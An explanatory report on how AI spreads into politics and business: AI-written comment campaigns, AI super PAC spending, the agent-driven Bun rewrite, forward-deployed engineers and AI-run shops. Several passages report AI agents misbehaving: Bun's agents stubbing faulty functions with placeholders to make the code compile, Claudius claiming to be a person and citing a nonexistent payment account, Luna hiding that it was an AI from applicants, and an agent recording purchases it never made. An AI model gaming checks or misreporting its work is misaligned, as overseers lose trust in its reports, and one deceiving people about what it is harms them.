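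It's also unclear whether the comments decided the vote. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said in a sponsored article that the platform had made the ultimate difference, but consultants benefit from claiming credit. By Klink's account, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court, and about 250 people joined the meeting to speak for or against them. Still, the result would have been reversed if two board members had voted the other way, so even a small influence from the emails could have decided it.

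Something similar happened in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering when to enforce a rule phasing out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters asking for more economic analysis first. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for the campaign, and the oil company Chevron gave the group about $150,000 in the same quarter. The regulator's staff then recommended a one-year delay. Takemura notes that ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle they had never written. Again, we can't know what the staff would have recommended without the letters.

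AI did not have to be very persuasive in either case. A board member who hears of 20,000 objections may take them as a sign of what voters want, even without reading any. To get that effect, a lobbyist needs many letters that look different from one another, which AI can produce very cheaply. The effect may not last, because it depends on officials believing that real people wrote the letters. The South Coast district is considering a secure website for comments.

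California's legislature has also responded, by passing a bill under which AI systems don't count as a "person" entitled to comment at public meetings or request public records. The governor has signed it, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). An analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), cites the South Coast comments as an example of comments that appeared to be AI-generated, but doesn't mention CiviClick's denial. Two civil liberties groups objected that the bill would make it harder for people to take part without doing much about fraud.

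### Election spending and loyal users

AI companies and their investors also try to influence legislators with money. In the 2026 midterm elections, they did so mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

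The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent partly to punish state lawmakers who push for AI rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

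Neither side has gained much from its spending. The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

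The win rates that super PACs often cite are poor measures of their influence, because they can include many candidates who were likely to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that the cryptocurrency industry's largest group won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. Losses are weak evidence that a group lacks influence, since it may spend the most where its candidate is in trouble. White also thinks that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, which could change how lawmakers vote without changing any election result.

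All this is persuasion by companies that sell AI, so it isn't evidence about persuasion by AI. A super PAC could have bought the same advertising in 2016. The question for self-deployment is whether AI makes such campaigns cheaper or more effective, and we can't tell that from the election results.

Satisfied customers may be more useful to an AI company than advertising. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had become attached to the old model, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. People had come to like GPT-4o through ordinary use, and that was enough to make them campaign for it. An eight-week experiment on basic income wouldn't detect this kind of influence.

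The protest resembles the Uber precedent, in which customers made banning the service politically risky. But OpenAI could restore the model quickly, and the people complaining were its own customers. A regulator who wants to withdraw a medical AI system answers to many people besides the system's users. The protest also shows only that users can resist having AI taken away, not that they can make an institution adopt it.

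### When both sides have the same tools

Opponents of rapid AI adoption have many potential supporters. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll from October 2026. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs were already changing their tactics before the election in response to a backlash in both parties.

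Public opposition doesn't automatically slow adoption, though. It matters most when somebody needs the public's permission. People can vote against a data centre near their home and still use ChatGPT at work, and with more than a billion people using AI, many must be doing something like this.

Opponents can also use AI. A British service called Objector scans planning applications for possible grounds to object, then writes letters to the council and speeches for its meetings. Its founders built it after spending hundreds of hours opposing a project near their home, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Property developers already have lawyers and planning consultants, so a tool like this may help neighbours more than it helps developers.

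Even if both sides have equally good AI and neither gains an advantage in any single argument, AI can change the outcome by letting people have more arguments. For example, a data centre might need five approvals, and its opponents might only have time to contest two. If the developer wins each contested approval 80% of the time and every uncontested one, the project goes ahead 64% of the time (0.8²). If AI makes objecting easy enough for the opponents to contest all five, that falls to 33% (0.8⁵), even though the developer is as persuasive as before.

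Adoption is more likely when a seller needs to persuade only one of several buyers. If ten competing firms each have an independent 10% chance of buying an AI system, the chance that at least one buys it is 65%. The others may then feel pressure to follow. People who want to prevent this have to persuade all ten firms not to buy, and they may not know that the firms are considering a purchase.

When both sides have equally good tools, the tools therefore tend to help whichever side benefits if no decision is reached. The builder of a data centre needs permits, so opponents benefit from a stalemate. A company already selling a legal AI product benefits if legislators can't agree on a law to restrict it. Deadlock therefore helps the AI industry on some issues and hurts it on others. Leading the Future benefits from deadlock in a state legislature that is considering new AI rules, but it needs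 Congress to act if it wants a national law that overrides the states. The gas industry had the same advantage in Southern California, where the campaign only had to stop a new rule. That slowed the spread of a different new technology, the electric heat pump.

AI companies may have a head start in persuasion, but it helps them less if officials stop listening. If both sides send a regulator 20,000 well-written letters, the regulator can no longer learn anything from the number of letters, and reading them all would take months. Officials would probably rely more on people they already know and on those who turn up in person. That would help established trade associations and organized residents, while a new AI company would still have to get a meeting.

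## Using AI to reorganize existing companies

A company that has agreed to buy AI still has most of the work to do. The imaginary company in the earlier example spent 6 of the 36 months deciding and 18 on technical integration, reorganization and training. AI agents have made rewriting old software far quicker when it has good tests, but that is only one part of the work. People still do most of the rest with AI's help, and in 2026 the leading AI companies raised billions of dollars to supply more people to do it.

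### The work of reorganizing

| Work | What AI starts from | What it can produce | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out how work is done | Emails, support tickets, software logs, interviews | A map of the usual steps and exceptions | Explain what nobody wrote down |
| Redesigning it | The map, costs and goals | Several new versions of the process | Choose one and deal with whoever loses by it |
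| Rewriting old software | The old code and its tests | New code that passes the tests | Decide which old behaviour matters and approve the release |
| Moving data and permissions | Databases and access lists | Cleaned records and a proposed access list | Grant access and answer for mistakes |
| Changing jobs and authority | Job descriptions and workloads | Draft roles and schedules | Negotiate, appoint and dismiss |
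| Training | The new process and staff's questions | Lessons and answers at any hour | Practise, and give staff time to do so |

An AI agent that can read a company's emails and logs could probably work out how invoices are usually processed much faster than a consultant who has to interview employees. But it won't discover that a clerk always phones one supplier because its faxes are illegible, unless the clerk mentions it. Drafting a new process is even easier, but adopting it is difficult when the cheapest version takes approvals away from the finance department and the head of finance objects.

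Permissions pose a different problem. An agent that handles refunds can't work without enough access to the payment system, but if it has too much, one mistake or successful attack could be expensive. AI can draft the access list, but a company will want a person who can be held accountable to approve it.

Redesigning jobs also means changing how workers are paid. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba did this when it tested an AI agent in customer service in August 2024. Workers supervised the agent in the chats it was suited to and handled the rest themselves. For the suitable chats, their pay depended on the number of chats, whether or not the agent did the work, so they had one less reason to keep it out. Alibaba tested the arrangement on 302 randomly chosen workers for 17 days, while 345 others worked as before, and began extending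 it to everyone the next day. That left almost no time to study the results, so managers had presumably already decided. A company with a working design and willing managers can therefore change jobs quickly.

Unwritten knowledge is again a problem for training. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment at the clothing company Gap, pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. To prevent generic plans, the researchers required every item to include a number or a specific detail, such as a named system or dataset. A model can write a generic plan for any clothing company, but Gap's staff know which of its systems are troublesome.

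### Half a million lines in 11 days

Old software is a familiar obstacle to reorganizing a company, and rewriting it was long considered a bad idea. In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to start again from scratch "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make" (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). A rewrite could occupy a team for years and leave customers with the product they already had. Two projects from 2026 suggest that the advice against rewriting is out of date, at least for some software.

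The faster one involved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of crashes and memory leaks. Bun was written mostly in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Rust, another language, catches many memory mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how he used Claude, Anthropic's AI, to move Bun from Zig to Rust.

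Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections.

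Sumner had to notice the agents' mistakes. Two minutes into the full run, they were disrupting each other's work with commands that hid or discarded changes, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile (translate into a form the computer can run), agents replaced some faulty functions with placeholders and added long comments to explain their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He usually corrected the instructions instead of the code, so that one correction applied to all the agents.

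After the code compiled, the agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed whatever failed. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On the eleventh day, every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports, and Sumner merged the new code into the main version.

In the second project, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). GitHub replaced the old code one component at a time and kept releasing new versions throughout.

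| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | Over 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

By these estimates, AI made the Bun rewrite about 33 times faster and the GitHub one about four to seven times faster. The estimates come from engineers whose employers sell the AI they used. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a version of Claude that wasn't yet public. Toub also had help at GitHub, where teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software (Jovanović 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). Even so, the estimates would have to be very far off for AI to have saved no time. Both engineers also say their rewrites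 would have been too expensive to do without AI. If so, the speed-up understates AI's effect.

Writing the code soon stopped being the slow step in Bun's Rust rewrite. Tom Lockwood, a developer who distrusted the publicity, checked Bun's public records for *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026). By 27 July, 74 days after the merge, Bun had not issued a numbered release of the Rust version. Open change proposals from its automated account had nearly doubled in under three weeks, from 1,277 to 2,475. Even if agents had written the code instantly, they would have saved at most 11 of the 85 days the rewrite had taken by then.

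Lockwood's check doesn't show that the software failed. Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on the new version since 17 June, and Sumner reports that it started slightly faster but hardly anyone noticed any other change. But a company can take a risk with its own product that it wouldn't take with everyone else's, and writing code faster doesn't remove delays such as the months of security review and bug fixing before a general release.

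### Why tested software is an easy case

An existing program gives an agent an unusually precise description of the goal, because the new version should do whatever the old one did. Bun also had tests that made over a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked equally well on both versions. An agent could make a change, learn within minutes whether it had worked, and keep trying all night without asking anyone.

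Companies can't use this method to check a new way of handling insurance claims, because a claims department has no list of a million correct answers, and some results, such as whether customers renew their policies, take a year to arrive. Companies can build a partial substitute from old cases, much as the logistics firm with the refrigerated trailers could test its system on invoices it had already paid. This works best for routine decisions with a clear right answer, and it works badly for anything that depends on how people react.

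Even Bun's tests missed errors. Sumner lists 19 known ones that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one case, a temporary value that agents had left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Engineer's Codex warns that agents are most likely to miss an old system's hidden behaviour. In a bank's 40-year-old payment system, this might include a rounding rule that three other systems depend on and no employee remembers.

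In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher Arie van Deursen criticized a Microsoft job advertisement that set the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". He admired the ambition but thought it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize a system of several million lines in months. Part of this criticism is now out of date, because the Bun rewrite covered 535,000 lines in 11 days, a rate of almost 1.5 million a month. His warning still seems right for the governments and banks whose board members he had in mind, because few of them have anything like Bun's tests. Their AI agents would first have to find out what the old system is supposed to do, which may mean asking people in a dozen departments.

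A faithful rewrite also leaves the work around the software unchanged. Sumner kept Bun's old structure so that his team would recognize it, much as the mill at Taftville kept its shafts when it bought an electric motor. But a rewrite can make later changes possible. GitHub wanted its agent software to run inside other programs, in six programming languages, which the old version made difficult. The rewrite removed that obstacle to new products, though people still had to decide what those products should be.

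### Trials of redesign, and some reversals

Far more experiments have tested adding AI to existing work than reorganizing the work around it. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), for example, reports randomized trials of seven AI applications at an online retailer, the largest with up to 13 million participants. The researchers kept prices and the rest of the workflow unchanged to isolate the effect of AI. That makes the results easier to interpret, but it excludes the kind of reorganization that produced most of the gains from electricity.

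Redesigns are also hard to test. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) points out that a company considering three ways of introducing AI usually has to choose one and wait months, without learning how the others would have gone. Randomly assigning the plans to whole teams or offices solves this, but mainly large companies can afford to do it. The paper proposes simulating a company's employees with AI and trying every plan on the simulation first. If that worked, it could remove whole rounds of trial and error. But the simulation would need to predict how particular people react to losing part of their job, and a company would have to run real trials to check whether it could.

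Without good trials, people often cite job cuts as evidence of redesign, but companies' explanations for them are unreliable. When Amazon announced in October 2025 that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, it told staff that it was removing layers of management and that AI was changing business. Days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were driven by culture and not really by AI, at least not yet. A company may credit AI because that is more flattering than admitting it hired too many people, or avoid mentioning AI because it fears a public backlash.

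Reversals are more informative, because a company rarely gains by inventing one. The payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because a voice bot had reduced calls. But the staff's union said that calls were increasing and that managers had to help answer them. The bank apologized and reversed the cuts within weeks.

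Both companies had redesigned jobs faster than they could find out whether the changes worked. Their mistakes became apparent quickly because customer service receives complaints every day. In a legal or engineering department, an equally bad redesign might go unnoticed for years. Two cases are weak evidence of how often such redesigns fail, because some have surely succeeded quietly and companies have no reason to announce those.

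### Engineers for hire and companies for sale

AI developers have responded to slow integration mainly by sending engineers to work inside customers' organizations. These *forward-deployed engineers* find out what the customer needs and build the system there. In May 2026 OpenAI set up a separate business for this, the OpenAI Deployment Company. According to the announcement, republished by Advent International, one of the company's investors, its engineers will work with leaders and front-line staff to decide where AI would help most and to "redesign organizational infrastructure".

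Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised more than $4 billion for its venture from investors including TPG, Brookfield, Advent and Bain. In the same month, Anthropic announced a similar company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, backed by about $1.5 billion. In *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), Anthropic says the new company will serve mid-sized companies and that Anthropic's engineers will work alongside the new company's. Many mid-sized companies have no employees who could do this work.

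The choice of private equity firms as investors also matters. These firms buy companies, change them and sell them again, so each firm already controls many potential customers. If a fund owns 50 businesses, a software company can start by persuading the fund instead of having to persuade each business's managers separately.

The most specific result so far comes from the Spanish bank BBVA, a founding partner of OpenAI's venture. Zhao Ying (2026), in *全力推动企业部署AI*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how an OpenAI engineer helped with an AI tool for analysing credit risk after BBVA's own team had worked on it for months. The engineer suggested a different design in which some AI agents check the work of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

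That halved the errors, but it is one project, reported by a customer with a stake in the programme. The tool was also still wrong a fifth of the time, which leaves plenty of work for the bank's analysts. The engineer supplied know-how, which factories also lacked when few architects understood electric drive. Having agents check each other's work is easy to copy, and it was also central to the Bun rewrite. If OpenAI builds such ideas into its products, the next bank may not need an engineer to supply them.

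For now, the engineers are scarce. Zhao reports that OpenAI's venture acquired about 150 with its first purchase, the consultancy Tomoro, and reached several hundred after buying a second firm, Northslope. The venture places one to five engineers with each customer for months to years. If it had 400 engineers in teams of four, and each team finished two projects a year, it would complete 200 projects a year and take 100 years to do one project for each of 20,000 companies.

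Partners can increase the number. OpenAI is putting $150 million into a network that includes the consultancies Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture. Greiner (2026) reports in *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* that IBM's consulting business will include engineers trained by OpenAI. This is some evidence against the claim that AI can already deploy itself. OpenAI can use as many of its own agents as it likes, including unreleased models, yet it still bought two companies with human staff. Customers may trust a person more, but that would also limit self-deployment.

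Some investors go further and buy traditional companies to reorganize them around AI. Thrive Holdings, an offshoot of the investment firm Thrive Capital, buys accounting and IT services businesses. OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings in December 2025 and agreed to place its own staff in those businesses. The venture capital firm General Catalyst has backed similar purchases of call centres and IT support companies. Human managers remain in charge of the companies.

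Suppose an accounting firm has revenue of $10 million a year, spends $6 million on staff and $3 million on other costs, and makes a profit of $1 million. If AI lets it do the same work while spending a sixth less on staff, profit doubles to $2 million before the cost of the AI. A company that sells the firm AI software can charge only part of the extra $1 million. Someone who buys the firm keeps everything left after paying for the AI, and can probably also sell the firm for about twice as much. But profit rises only if the firm cuts its payroll or takes on more clients with the same staff. The new owner therefore has a strong reason to complete the reorganization, whereas an ordinary customer may buy the software without reorganizing.

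### What an owner can and can't order

People who expect reorganization to remain slow point out that most of the remaining obstacles are social and don't depend on how capable the AI is. Much of the knowledge a company relies on isn't written down. The managers who would have to approve a new structure may have no role in it. Lawyers worry about who is liable when an agent makes a mistake, and unions defend jobs. Pereira and her co-authors found resistance from legal and compliance departments, which is consistent with this view.

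The usual reply is that all these people work for an owner, who can push through a reorganization by replacing a reluctant manager, accepting a legal risk or closing a department. Sometimes weekly questions from the president are enough, as at the logistics firm. Private equity firms routinely make such changes, and competition may force other owners to do the same.

This reply is strong for managers, because an owner can remove them, but weaker for unwritten knowledge. An owner can order staff to describe their work to an AI agent, but can't easily tell whether they have left out the important part, and staff who expect the agent to replace them have good reason to hold it back. Dismissing them first is worse, because the knowledge leaves with them. Owners would do better to reward staff for sharing it, for instance by guaranteeing their jobs for a few years or giving them part of the savings,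 but that makes the reorganization slower or more expensive.

Owners also can't override people who don't work for them. A bank that lets AI approve loans still answers to its regulator and the courts. In Germany, an employer that wants to introduce software capable of monitoring staff generally needs the agreement of the elected works council, if there is one, or a ruling from an arbitration panel. Commonwealth Bank's owners and managers wanted the 45 job cuts, but the union helped to stop them. Such resistance can be useful, as it was here, because the union turned out to know more about call volumes than the people who planned the cuts.

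### Is AI doing the redesign?

In every case here that is detailed enough to tell, people used AI to do the redesign. Sumner chose the new language, decided to translate everything at once, noticed when the agents took shortcuts, and merged the code himself. An engineer gave BBVA its new design. The agents did a great deal of work between those decisions, including most of the checking. Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code.

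AI could reduce the work between decisions to almost nothing while the decisions themselves still take as long as before. Suppose a reorganization needs 40 decisions from a committee that meets every two weeks and settles five at each meeting. It will take 16 weeks, even if AI prepares every proposal overnight. Better proposals might let the committee settle ten at each meeting, which would cut this to eight weeks. If the company instead let AI make the 30 least important decisions, the committee could settle the other ten in four weeks at the original pace, but it would not have reviewed most of the changes.

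## Companies run by AI

In an *AI-run company*, AI makes most operating decisions, though people may own the company, approve some decisions or do some of the work. A company that starts this way has no old departments to reorganize, existing staff to retrain or committee that must agree to hand over its powers. Its founder can build every procedure around the AI from the first day, much as a factory owner in the 1920s could design a new building for unit drive without having to remove old shafts.

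An AI-run company can avoid most internal delays, but not those that other people cause. It still needs a landlord, a bank, suppliers and customers, and the rest of the world hasn't reorganized. Some equipment is also awkward for AI to use. Lukas Petersson runs Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI by letting it run real shops and cafés. At a business conference, he joked that "there's no API for a coffee maker," meaning that software has no standard way to operate one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

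By late 2026 AI had run several small businesses, always with human help. One, a shop in San Francisco, lost money. Another, a small software business, more than doubled its monthly revenue, but the figures come from the company that developed the AI.

### Workers that can be copied and merged

*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes how companies run by AI might eventually work. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who pressed Amodei on slow diffusion, developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and Patel is only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how companies of such AIs would operate.

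Patel thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to the fact that AIs are digital. A company can run as many copies of an outstanding AI engineer as it has computers for, and it can also copy whole teams that have worked well together. Because the cost of training is spread over all the copies, the company can afford to give them expertise that would take a person decades to acquire.

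Managers can be copies as well. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can't personally oversee its roughly 200,000 employees and learns about their work through filtered reports. Copies of an AI chief executive could review every product plan and answer every customer. A central AI could merge what the copies learned, either by reading their summaries or by changing the model itself. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one role, because a single overlooked risk could cost it tens of billions.

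Whole companies could reproduce in the same way. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Patel quotes, asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every industry, and answered that they are made of people, who can't be copied. If software did all the work, an owner could copy a successful company into a new line of business, change a few things and see whether the copy did better.

Copying companies could speed up absorption because a new way of operating would have to be worked out only once, rather than site by site as with electric drive. A copied company would start with that knowledge, although it would still have to learn how its new industry differed.

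Copies also share their mistakes. Suppose an AI worker gets 50 decisions in 1,000 wrong. An independent checker who catches 90% of the errors lets 5 through. If the checker is a copy with mostly the same blind spots, and catches 20%, it lets 40 through. Different instructions can make a copy a better checker, as they seem to have done in the Bun rewrite, where some agents only looked for faults. A shared mistake is also easier to correct, since one new instruction can reach every copy, but every branch of the company makes the mistake until somebody notices it.

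Patel accepts that a company also needs an outside check on its plans, and thinks profits and losses will provide one. That check can be slow. Suppose a shop wants to know whether a new layout raises the share of visitors who buy something from 10% to 12%. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 3,800 visitors for each layout to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 visitors a month, the test would take almost eight months, however fast the manager thinks. A hundred similar shops that pooled their results would need just over two days. Pooling results therefore helps a lot when a company does the same thing in many places, but hardly helps with a single large decision, such as whether to enter a new market.

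Patel expects copying to remove the conflict between a company's goals and those of its employees, but says in a footnote that the conflict between the company and its shareholders would get worse. The AI managers would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know "roughly nothing".

### A shop in Anthropic's office

The real trials have been much humbler.

| Trial | Length | What people did | Result |
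|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | About a month in 2025 | Restocked it and acted as the wholesaler | Lost money |
| Office shops, second phase | Several months in 2025 | Delivered goods, checked purchases, stepped in after mistakes | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Five months in 2026, still open | Signed the lease, employed the staff, approved large purchases | Lost almost $40,000 |
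| Three digital businesses | Two for over two months and one for a week, by November 2026 | Set goals and approved major decisions | One grew, one was 3% below its level at purchase, one was too new to judge |

Anthropic and Andon Labs set up the office shop, which was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. An AI agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees. Willison, in a post also called *Project Vend*, quotes Claudius's instructions to make a profit and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

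Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful products, but it ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After somebody questioned this, it announced that it would end discounts, then brought them back within days. For a few hours it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not have hired Claudius, but that better tools and instructions could fix many of its faults.

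Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the company's attempt at this. The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius got customer-tracking software, a better web browser and a way to see what each item had cost. The business expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and it rarely lost money in a given week.

One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow procedures. It had to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, which led it to quote higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones. An AI-run company may have no old procedures to replace, but it still has to develop new ones, partly by trial and error.

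Anthropic had less success when it put another AI agent, Seymour Cash, above Claudius as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop money. It turned down over 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

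Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until a human colleague pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Dividing the work between agents helped more than supervising it. A third agent, which only designed and ordered merchandise, made a profit on many of its products and left Claudius free to sell food and drinks.

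It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions changed too. Customers had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for discounts. In June 2026 Petersson said he didn't think people could do much better at running the vending machine, according to Lichtenberg. But another Andon agent struggled before the conference where he said this, when about 25 Fortune journalists sent it dozens of requests for conference supplies at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had never made and ordered everything in a rush the night before.

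### An AI manager with human staff

Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, was a harder test because the AI had to manage people. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a shop with a three-year lease, a company card and $100,000, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, designed the brand, set the opening hours and hired two full-time workers after phone interviews. In some cases, it didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked.

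People still did a lot behind the scenes. Andon's founders signed the lease, and its staff approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

Luna often made mistakes that a person with a little common sense would avoid. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It chose a painter based in Afghanistan for the shopfront. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email everyone to ask who could come in. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* also describes two doctors who tried to buy mugs in June, when Luna was offline and nobody had authorized the human employee to accept payment. The purchase took two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

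Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), published by Time in August, reported that Luna had dismissed a worker. Luna was less decisive than the title suggests. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the attendance rules it wrote and had told staff not to worry about being late. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), an Andon employee asked Luna to find the rules again, and Luna then advised a formal warning. The employee replied that the worker had already had several warnings and that he had asked the worker to consider whether the job was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this reply, and people at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

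Andon itself called this a leading question. The case is therefore poor evidence either that AI managers will be ruthless or that they can deal with a difficult employee. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Instead, the shop lost almost $40,000 in five months, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Time's report. At that rate, the original $100,000 would last about a year. Andon says it never expected a profit. Many new shops lose money at first, so a fair test would compare this one with a similar shop managed by a human.

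A café in Sweden run by Andon's AI passed an inspection by the labour authorities. Petersson, an enthusiast for AI-run companies, guesses that AI could already replace the people running a vending business, and that it could do the same at a company like Walmart in about two years and in health care in five. He expects AI to be smarter than people within two or three years, so he attributes the difference to two familiar obstacles, regulation and physical unpredictability.

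### Three purchased businesses

Some earlier "AI chief executives" were appointed largely for publicity. The Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft appointed a virtual executive called Tang Yu, and the spirits maker Dictador appointed a robot called Mika. PYMNTS notes that people still made the major decisions at both companies. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, has given its AI much more to do.

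In July 2026 Skyfall planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and double its revenue within six months. An AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank account and file the taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

*Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on three digital businesses that Skyfall AI had bought by 9 November and put under Steve-001, a group of specialized AI agents. Monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at one business, but at another it was still 3% below its level at purchase. The third had been running on Steve for only a week. The 3% shortfall may be better than it looks, because Skyfall says that business had been losing revenue for five years before it stabilized.

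Nobody knows how the businesses would have done under a human manager, and Skyfall's announcement gives neither profits nor revenue in dollars. A rise of 127.7% could mean going from $1,000 a month to $2,277, which might take only a few new customers. A company can also increase revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers are worth. And Skyfall measured the growth over a quarter, but Steve had been in charge for "over two months", so some of it may have come before Steve took over.

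A human owner sets the businesses' direction and makes the critical decisions, although the announcement also calls them autonomous. Before Steve acts, a program compares the proposed action with the owner's rules and allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might let Steve pay refunds of up to $30 and approve larger ones personally. Day-to-day work can continue while a bigger decision waits for the owner.

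Skyfall bought existing businesses rather than building new ones around AI, but it looked for businesses run by their owners or a handful of staff, so there was little to reorganize. The trial is therefore better evidence on whether AI can operate a small business than on whether buying a large one would be a quick way to change it.

### How two agents got stuck

Steve's most instructive problem arose during a routine website update. A growth agent, which worked on attracting customers, assigned an engineering agent to put the new version online. The engineering agent sent the task straight back, and the two kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access needed to make the change.

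Human departments also pass work back and forth. If marketing and engineering each think the other is responsible for updating the website, the job can sit in an inbox for weeks until an annoyed manager steps in. AI agents can hand the job back and forth far more often in that time without either getting annoyed, and both may look busy while the website stays unchanged.

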